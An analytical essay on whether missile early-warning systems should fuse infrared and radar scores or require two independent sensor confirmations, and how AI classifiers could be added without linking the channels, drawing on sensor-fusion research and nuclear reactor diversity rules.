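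A threshold of +7 would reject this event, but a high enough infrared score can pass any threshold. If a radar that detects 95 per cent of missiles finds nothing, that subtracts only 3 from the score, so an infrared score of +10 would still meet the threshold. The radar could subtract more if it identified the object as a known satellite.

### The case for merging

The agreement rule ignores the evidence in the table's second row because neither channel reaches +3. Yet two scores of +2.5 together make the data nearly 150 times as probable in an attack as otherwise, which is stronger evidence than scores of +6 and −2. If the scores are correct, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that a threshold on the merged score detects the most attacks possible for any given rate of false alarms.

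*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, makes the same case for robots. It treats each sensor's output as a probabilistic observation and combines these observations into an estimate more precise than any one sensor provides, giving less weight to whichever sensor is less reliable at that moment.

Merged systems can also keep working after losing a sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a driving model trained with sensors randomly withheld. The model kept 87.9 per cent of its overall detection score without cameras and 79.7 per cent without lidar. A rule that requires infrared and radar to agree cannot confirm an attack once an enemy has disabled the satellites or the radars. However, a merged system that has lost a sensor can issue a verdict that looks the same as one based on both sensors, unless its designers label it.

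*Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a merged tracker that missed only about 0.3 per cent of objects and could continue on radar alone when the camera failed. But one false radar object also appeared as a false person in the merged output. A rule requiring radar and camera to agree would have prevented this if the camera had found nobody there.

Merging is also attractive because it can speed up warning. If the infrared score alone passes the threshold, a merged system can declare an attack while the missile is still below the radar's horizon and the radar score is zero. This avoids the wait for the second sensor that an agreement rule would require, but the radar doesn't detect the missile any sooner. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, finds the logic of integrated warning compelling but cautions that faster warning may leave less time for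 interpretation and consultation.

Some analysts expect merging to cut false alarms too. In an April 2026 study for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Richter and Makena Tom cite several Chinese analysts who believe that AI in nuclear early warning could improve sensor data, help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. Merging can certainly help compared with using a single sensor. In the table's third row, an infrared score of +4 would raise an alarm by itself, but the radar evidence lowers the total to +1.

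Merging has less of an advantage if each channel sends only yes or no. Chair and Varshney showed in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that the best rule in that case compares a weighted sum of the decisions with a threshold, with weights that depend on each sensor's error rates. If each channel detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false report in 1 of every 1,000 other events, a "yes" adds 6.9 and a "no" subtracts 3.0, so one of each gives 3.9. The best rule therefore requires both reports if the threshold is above 3.9, and accepts either if it is lower.

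If 1 in 1,000 events is an attack, requiring both sensors is best unless a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. This fits an older result by Stearns, summarised in *Optimal data fusion strategies using multiple-sensor detection systems*, that requiring both sensors is better when false alarms must be rare.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The mathematical case for merging depends on correct scores. Suppose a glint unlike anything in the training data made the classifier overconfident, so it gave an infrared score of +6 instead of +2. The correct total is zero, which is no evidence either way, but the system still declares an attack. An agreement rule limits this damage because an exaggerated infrared score still counts as only one report.

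The weights are also hard to obtain. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) calls the best rule "clairvoyant" when it uses the sensors' true detection probability, which designers often do not know. Warning crews can count false reports in everyday traffic, but without real attacks they cannot measure how often the sensors would miss one. Counting how many sensors report an attack does not require the detection probability.

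Adding the scores also assumes independent errors. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* derives a more general rule for correlated decisions, which matches Chair and Varshney's only when all the correlations are zero. With the error rates above, two reports of an attack total +13.7 if the errors are independent. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, the correct total is only about +9.1, which makes the evidence a hundred times weaker. Correlated errors defeat an agreement rule too, but a merged system would also report a probability of attack that is far too high, and officers might trust that number more than two plain reports.

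A damaged sensor can make the merged result worse than a working sensor's result alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found this in systems that label three-dimensional street scenes, where faults and calibration drift cut the scores of leading models by 5 to 16 percentage points. A version that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a strong rival. Such estimates help with damage the model can recognise, but they are also learned and can be wrong.

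### Networks that rely on one input

A network that receives both sensors' data may learn to use mainly one of them. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) named this effect, a "modality" being one type of input, and proved that jointly training a simplified two-input network produces useful features from only some of the inputs. The network learns from the inputs that better match its random starting values, so two training runs on the same data could produce models that rely on different sensors.

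They also trained networks to classify items from pictures and text. The best network using only one of these inputs outperformed the joint network, which used both. For some categories, such as "fabric", the joint network learned nothing useful from the pictures, although a network trained only on pictures had some success.

This happens because such networks use a separate encoder to extract features from each input but train all the encoders on the errors of a shared classifier. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* that once one input dominates the classifier's output, the shared error mostly reflects that input and gives the slower-learning encoder a poor training signal.

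Their remedy measures what each encoder has learned and strengthens the weaker one's training signal, by a factor of two at most. When it was combined with an older method that restrains the stronger input, accuracy rose from about 62 to 71 per cent at recognising emotions from faces and voices. It did no better than the best earlier method on two datasets where text alone was almost sufficient. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) adds that such balancing methods act only during training and do not correct a finished model's dependence on one input.

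Zhou and colleagues tested finished driving models that combine camera and radar data. Heavily blurring the camera images cut the accuracy of two object detectors by about a quarter, while removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut it by less than 3 per cent. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to how the detectors are designed. Car radars return few points, and such detectors commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. Radar data can therefore support a camera detection but can hardly contradict it or reveal an object the camera missed.

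A warning radar produces much richer data than a car's radar, so the imbalance might be smaller in missile warning. But a fusion system that started from infrared launch reports and searched for matching radar tracks would have the same structure. It might also perform well on ordinary launches, which the satellites detect reliably, so its dependence on infrared would go unnoticed until a glint or a fault made the satellite data wrong. Engineers can test for this dependence by corrupting or removing one input and measuring how much the output changes, as Zhou and colleagues did.

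Inspecting the network is less useful because, as Cao and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from its learned weights before deployment which sensor it will rely on. Their separate camera and lidar detectors did show which sensor had found each object. They turned those results into a map of each sensor's reliability around the car and added it to four fusion networks, which improved the networks' accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points. A system can therefore keep separate results for each sensor while also merging their data, and the separate results can make the merged model more accurate.

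### Fused verdicts in Chinese military writing

China has both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom conclude from Chinese military and technical writing that it probably does not require this. They argue that a command centre can check one sensor against another only if it knows which sensor produced which data, and that combining the data into one verdict can make detections harder to trace to their source. Under time pressure, operators might then rely on a confident combined verdict instead of waiting for two systems to agree.

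Richter and Tom cite a study by researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, who tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by merging data from several sensors. Other researchers with military affiliations used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements into one output. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike US military analysts. Anyone with that concern would have good reason to prefer a merged score with a low threshold to a rule that requires both sensors to detect an attack.

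Richter and Tom list three signs that would suggest a surviving cross-check:

- Fused results only advise or support, and do not form the basis for using nuclear weapons.
- Separate algorithms assess each type of sensor's data.
- Chinese leaders discuss the risk of false alarms more openly.

They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions. The first two are more informative because leaders could talk about false alarms without changing how the sensors work together.

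Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes a confident judgement difficult, and that merging data does not prove that China has no two-sensor requirement. Researchers tend to publish new methods, and a journal article on fusion does not show what a command centre uses. China would probably keep a two-sensor rule secret, so its absence from journals is weak evidence that no such rule exists. Some of the false-alarm research they cite concerns infrared satellites alone, which would fit a system that assesses infrared and radar data separately. The study is stronger as an account of how merging could displace a cross-check than as evidence that this has happened in China.

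### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input

Separate verdicts can also help a classifier decide when to abstain. If models for different sensors disagree, the event may be unlike anything in their training data, so a classifier could abstain even when its own confidence is high.

*MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs using several types of data. It contains more than 85,000 video clips of human actions. In the main tests, one classifier used the video and another used optical flow, a record of how parts of the image move. *MultiOOD* measured their disagreement by adding up the differences between their probabilities. If one classifier gives "missile" 0.9 and "not a missile" 0.1, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8, the disagreement is 0.7 + 0.7, or 1.4, on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 2.

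On one dataset, the average distance was 0.63 for familiar actions and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that when training hasn't covered an action, each classifier guesses from its own type of data. They then trained the classifiers to agree on the correct category but disagree on the others, and added artificial unfamiliar examples. For one detection method on another dataset, these changes reduced the share of unfamiliar clips that passed as familiar from 32 to 11 per cent, with the cut-off set to accept 95 per cent of familiar clips.

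That training method needs more than two categories. If the only categories are "missile" and "not a missile", removing the correct one leaves a single category, and training the classifiers to differ on it would also train them to differ on the correct answer. A warning classifier would need finer categories, such as missile types, space launches, aurora and sunlit cloud.

A 2025 follow-up, *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, produced the artificial examples by randomly swapping features between two types of data. This was ten times as fast as the 2024 method for detection and outperformed existing ways of making such examples in most tests.

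In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, however, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) found simple disagreement between classifiers to be a "weak indicator" of unfamiliar input. This is compatible with the earlier averages, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. Classifiers can also disagree about an action that is familiar but ambiguous.

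Doorenbos and colleagues instead compared the single-input predictions with the merged one. On familiar clips, a simple weighted sum of the separate predictions closely matched the merged prediction, and a large gap suggested an unfamiliar clip. In two tests, the share of unfamiliar clips accepted as familiar was 10 to 16 percentage points lower with this method than with plain disagreement. Their full detector, which also used other signals, was the best on average, but it still accepted about 40 per cent of unfamiliar clips in the tests with the widest range of familiar actions. A merged system would need to keep a separate output for each sensor to use this method.

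Software normally calculates optical flow from the video itself, so these results are only a rough guide to two physically different sensors. Infrared and radar might give a clearer signal, but they also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as a fault in one sensor or a missile still below the radar's horizon.

Shared training makes disagreement a weaker warning signal because it can lead both models to the same guess. Suppose two models guess independently on unfamiliar events, each choosing "missile" half the time. They disagree on 50 per cent of these events. If common training data lead them to the same guess on 60 per cent of the events and they guess independently on the rest, they disagree on only 20 per cent. Separately trained models make correlated errors, which suggests that some overlap is likely even without a common model.

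Some developers train models for different sensors to match each other. Farzanullah, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC*, studied a model trained to give similar internal representations to camera images and radio signals from the same scene. They warn that the learned match can fail in new surroundings while the model remains highly confident, and they added a separate test that compares each new scene with known locations. Dong and colleagues' method shows that joint training can also increase disagreement between models, but only if designers aim for it, and both models then depend on the same training process and labels.

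Even with separate training, comparing the two channels' yes-or-no verdicts cannot expose a false confirmation, because in that case both channels have reported an attack, and their agreement would make the event look familiar.

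## How could a classifier be added while keeping the two confirmations independent?

The most cautious way to add a classifier would be to use it in only one channel, keep a conventional detection path that it cannot suppress, and never count its output as a confirmation. Designers have to remove links between the channels in advance, because officers cannot detect those links from the reports. The nuclear power industry has faced a similar problem since it began putting software into reactor protection systems, and its rules are public.

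### How US regulators look for shared failures in reactors

A reactor protection system shuts down a reactor when measurements such as pressure leave their safe range. It has several redundant divisions, often four, so one broken part cannot disable it. But if all the divisions run the same software, one bug can disable them together.

Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, describes how to find such weaknesses. The analyst divides the system into blocks, the smallest parts whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment, and decides which blocks are similar enough to fail together. Without having to find the bug or estimate its probability, the analyst then assumes that all the similar blocks fail at once, in the most harmful credible way, and works out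 whether the rest of the plant can cope.

The same exercise works for missile warning. If an infrared classifier reports a missile that does not exist, radar detects nothing, so there is no false confirmation. If the classifier instead discards a real missile, the result is a missed confirmation. If both channels use copies of one trained model, the analyst must assume that both report the same false missile. The software that matches plumes to radar tracks could also produce a false confirmation by itself. The analyst can therefore identify the common model and the matching software as weak points without a value for b, the share of errors with a common cause.

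Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity and ranks ways of achieving each. The counterparts in the last column are suggestions for missile warning.

| Kind of diversity | Strongest form for a reactor | Counterpart in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Different quantities measured through different physical effects | Infrared and radar |
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A learned classifier in one channel, fixed rules in the other |
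| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Separately designed tracking programs |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Different computers and processors |
| Human | Different companies | Contractors that work on only one channel |
| Functional | Different mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Detecting a launch and tracking an approaching object |

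US missile warning has strong signal diversity but weaker human diversity, because Raytheon and SciTec work on both channels. Hiring different companies for the two channels would not be enough. The equipment ranking places two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers, and Preckshot warns that two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board.

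None of the six kinds covers training data. The closest rule is in the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers. If an applicant relies on diversity within a digital system to rule out a common-cause failure, the diverse parts may not share resources, such as memory or power supplies, whose failure could disable safety functions. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. A simulator that generates training data for both warning channels is arguably such a tool.

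Regulators have no validated number for how much diversity is enough. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) proposes a method for scoring diversity, but the NRC cautions that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for a decision.

The NRC's four-part policy on common-cause failures requires an applicant to assess the plant's vulnerability to these failures, analyse each one, and show that the plant can prevent or mitigate it or that it adds little risk. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail along with the digital system, unless another approach is equally safe.

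These rules have become more flexible. The NRC's policy approved in 1993 required a separate backup wherever a shared failure could disable a safety function, but the current policy, approved in 2023, also accepts evidence that the failure adds little risk. In November 2026 the NRC published draft changes to related guidance. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the changes would remove wording that seemed to bar plant owners from making digital changes to the reactor protection system. The NRC (2025) has also proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for reactor safety systems.

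The older, stricter rule suits missile warning better, because a designer using the newer exemption would have to show that linked errors add little risk. No one has published a measurement of how often those errors occur.

### A reactor can shut down

In a reactor, any one of several measurements can trigger a shutdown even if the others miss the problem. Diversity therefore mainly prevents missed shutdowns, and an unnecessary shutdown usually means some lost electricity. Strategic warning requires both kinds of sensor to agree, so diversity mainly prevents false confirmations. Commanders also have no equivalent of a shutdown to make the situation safe while they investigate.

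The NRC treats some unneeded actions in a reactor as potentially harmful. If a shared fault starts only part of the emergency cooling but signals that all of it has started, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started. But instruments on the equipment normally reveal an unneeded action, and officers have no such instruments to reveal a false confirmation.

Reactor engineers can also list the main accidents in advance and calculate how the plant would respond to each. They do not face an enemy who studies the protection system to find an event that defeats it. The reactor rules are therefore more useful for finding links between warning channels than for deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable.

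### Five ways to add a classifier

The designs below can be combined.

| Design | Protects against | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in one channel only | Shared models, training data and labels | No learned filtering in the other channel | Both channels may rely on the same wrong intelligence |
| Separate learned models in both channels | Some links through data, labels, teams and updates | Two datasets, two teams and slower updates | Errors may still coincide |
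| Conventional path in each channel | A classifier that dismisses a real attack | More false tracks for crews | Both paths use the same sensor |
| Classifier that can only annotate | False confirmations created by the classifier | Less benefit from a good classifier | Officers may give its notes too much weight |
| Direct line to sensor data | Faults in shared processing | Extra links, displays and trained staff | A sensor that is itself misled |

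If only one channel uses machine learning, infrared is the better choice because its crews have far more false tracks to remove, and radar can be used to check the classifier's output a few minutes later. Keeping the radar channel conventional would also suit nuclear planners, who according to Mishra and Reiner have historically preferred systems with transparent, predictable and verifiable reasoning. But the warning radars already run learned software for missile defence, so designers would have to keep its output out of the warning report. Conventional software can still make the same error as a classifier if both rely on the same mistaken intelligence about a missile.

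Using separate learned models in both the radar and infrared channels would leave more of the dependence between the two confirmations, because separate training data only partly reduced the correlation in the experiment by Gottschalk et al.

Staggered updates would give engineers a chance to catch a fault before it reached both channels. If new software ran in the infrared channel for three months before the radar channel received it, officers would evaluate about 64 events in that time, at the 1983 rate of 255 conferences on possible threats a year. A fault that caused a misjudgement in 1 in 20 events would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but one that did so in 1 in 1,000 would have only a 6 per cent chance. The delay could also leave a real attack unconfirmed, because if the update described a new foreign missile, the radar channel might not recognise it for those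 three months.

Running the conventional software alongside the classifier, and letting either release a report, would protect against a classifier that confidently dismisses a real missile. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of attacks and their misses correlate at 0.39, as in the camera and lidar experiment. The channel would then miss about 2.1 per cent. But false reports in each channel could double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, which would raise false confirmations from 1 in a million to 1 in 250,000 even if the channels were independent.

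Crews would also lose much of the benefit of a filter like the one for SBIRS if every track still had to reach a person. As a compromise, designers could let the classifier hide weak tracks while strong plumes always reached the crew. That would protect well against a large attack but less well against a single faint missile.

The two paths should also run on separate computers. Preckshot finds it hard to defend the claim that two programs on one computer are independent if only the operating system separates them. One-way data links between computers are safer, because a fault in the receiving computer cannot disturb the sender.

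A classifier that can only annotate reports cannot create a false confirmation by itself if the rule counts only the conventional reports. Letting it lower confidence in a report is riskier. In the earlier example, the two-sensor test missed 9.75 per cent of real attacks. If an infrared classifier wrongly cast doubt on 5 per cent of attacks, and officers then refused to count the infrared report, the test would miss 14.3 per cent. Officers could avoid this by treating the note as information and still counting the report, but they might be swayed by it even if told not to be. The clinicians who missed more treatments after a program deferred to them had been told that a deferral did not imply an opinion.

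A direct line to the sensors helped officers expose the false displays of 1979 and 1980. The NRC's requirement for independent control-room displays serves a similar purpose. The line is useful only if it branches off from each channel before any software the channels share. This matters more if FORGE processes satellite and radar data centrally. Officers cannot interpret the output of thousands of infrared detector cells by eye, so the line also needs its own simple display software and people who practise using it. A direct line would not have helped at Thule in 1960, when the radar's own data were misleading.

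The strongest combination would have conventional software in both channels, direct lines that bypass shared processing, and a classifier that annotates infrared tracks. If the classifier abstained, the crew would lose its annotations, but both channels would keep reporting. The drawback is that even an excellent classifier could not detect an attack that the conventional software had missed.

### What testing can show

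Testing can support a claim of independence, but it takes many trials to rule out rare errors. If a pair of channels gives a false confirmation with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≈ 3 / p

| False-confirmation rate to rule out | Trials needed with none seen | Trials needed with one seen |
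|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The higher figures given earlier were for 99 per cent confidence. Both sets of figures assume that the trials are drawn from the same mix of events that the system will meet in service. There have been no missile attacks on North America to use as trials. Foreign test launches can show whether the satellites detect plumes, but they test both the infrared and radar channels only if the missile crosses a warning radar's view.

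A simulator can run 3 million trials, but running more trials does not make up for a phenomenon it omits. Suppose that phenomenon causes 1 in 1,000 real ambiguous events, and both channels misread one in ten of those events together. The true false-confirmation rate is then at least 1 in 10,000. Three million simulated trials with no false confirmations would suggest a rate below 1 in a million, which is at least a hundred times too low. If the developers trained both classifiers with the same simulator, the tests would probably miss the phenomenon for the same reason the classifiers did.

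When an applicant relies on testing to rule out a common-cause failure, the NRC requires the tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is practical only for very simple devices. Even a 10-by-10-pixel infrared image with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions, so a learned classifier for such images could not pass this way.

Engineers can learn more from real data by checking how often one channel supports the other's false reports. The false-confirmation rate equals the infrared channel's false-report rate multiplied by the share of those reports that radar wrongly supports. If infrared is known to give a false report once in 1,000 events, about 30 false infrared reports, none supported by radar, would be enough to show a joint rate below 1 in 10,000. Archives of false infrared tracks could supply many such cases, but most would be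 tracks that crews easily dismissed, which are poor substitutes for a rare glint that misleads everyone.

Fault injection tests the links directly. Engineers deliberately corrupt one part, such as by adding a wrong entry to a threat library or shifting a clock, and check whether the error reaches both channels. If none of 300 injected faults reached both, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 faults of those kinds would. The test does not measure how often faults occur, and it does not cover kinds that nobody thought to inject. It also needs a separate facility, to avoid a repeat of the test-data alarms of 1979 and 1980.

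In shadow operation, a new classifier receives live data but its output goes only to engineers. This exposes it to the real mix of events without affecting warnings, and could quickly show whether two classifiers tend to abstain on the same events. Suppose each abstained on 5 per cent of the 6,500 potential missile events that infrared crews track in a month, and that radar covered all of them. Both would abstain on about 16 events if their abstentions were independent, but on about 93 if the correlation were 0.25. Even with much less radar coverage, a few months of data would be enough to distinguish these cases.

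Shadow operation cannot show how officers would react to the classifier, and a quiet year contains no jamming, deception or mass launch. Retraining the classifier also means redoing part of the work.

### What would specialists permit?

Specialists who have written about AI in nuclear command agree that people must decide whether to launch, but they differ on how much AI should shape the warning those people receive.

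In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, calls for detailed study before AI spreads further. He accepts AI for work such as weapon safety and warhead design. He also sees possible benefits in early warning, but worries that one model's error could spread through connected systems and that stressed officers would trust the model too readily. He would require disclosure when generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options, and would prohibit uses whose combined effects proved too dangerous.

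Shanahan extends this scrutiny to intelligence and conventional systems outside nuclear command, where decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their information. The same reasoning applies to a simulator or threat library that an outside office supplies to both warning channels. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI tools already supporting monitoring and detection in those systems. They count rule-based programs as AI, which may explain much of the difference between the two accounts.

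Hays would permit more, subject to certification. He thinks fusing early-warning data is a promising use, but he classes automated threat assessment by opaque models as high risk when it drives launch-on-warning decisions. He also warns that automation built for speed may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. He proposes a National NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) AI Certification Authority, with experts from the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, federally funded research centres and civilian life. It would set minimum standards for performance, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity and governance, oversee independent tests, and require recertification after any material change to a model or its surroundings.

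That list of standards does not include independence between sensor channels. An authority that certified an infrared classifier and a radar classifier separately could approve two good models that fail together, so it would also have to test them as a pair. Frequent software releases would make "material change" hard to define. Certification could delay urgent updates if every retraining counted, but if few did, the certificate would soon apply to a model no longer in use.

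Hays also suggests using three fully independent AI systems. One would run every day, and the other two would stay isolated until a crisis, then cross-check its recommendations. Isolation would protect them from some cyberattacks, and disagreement among the three could reveal a problem. But if their errors were as correlated as those of the nine language models in Kohli's study, the three systems would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. They could support the judgement in one channel but could not replace the other sensor.

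In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Marion Messmer (2025) of Chatham House, a British policy institute, is open to AI in early warning if it gives leaders more time. She would keep it out of launch decisions and wants all nuclear-armed states to commit to this, as Xi Jinping and Joe Biden did in 2024. Her main concerns are false alarms from models whose reasoning is hard to explain, and the scarcity of data from nuclear crises. A model trained on peacetime data could misread a crisis, and the same lack of crisis data limits shadow operation.

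Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, summarise a similar argument that better warning could give more time to consider a response. It would probably save little time where dual phenomenology applies. In the earlier timeline, the ground station reports a launch about two minutes after the satellite detects it, so faster infrared processing could save at most about two minutes. AI might also shorten NORAD's assessment, but not the wait for radar.

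Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alert is false and learns from past false alarms and system failures. It would draw on more than technical data, much as Petrov did in 1983. This fits the design in which a classifier may lower confidence in an attack but never confirm one.

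The public record contains only a handful of serious false alarms, far too few to train a reliable model. Engineers fixed many of the faults behind them, so the next false alarm will probably have a different cause. Classified records may hold many more minor cases.

Such an algorithm could still be useful if it worked well. If it flagged 90 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of real attacks, a flag would divide the odds of an attack by 18. If two independent sensor reports had put the probability of an attack at 90 per cent, a flag would lower it to 33 per cent, a strong reason to wait if time allowed. But an enemy who knew how the algorithm worked could make an attack resemble a false alarm. If this raised the share of real attacks flagged to 50 per cent, a flag should divide the odds by only 1.8, and officers who still divided by 18 would underestimate the odds of an attack tenfold.
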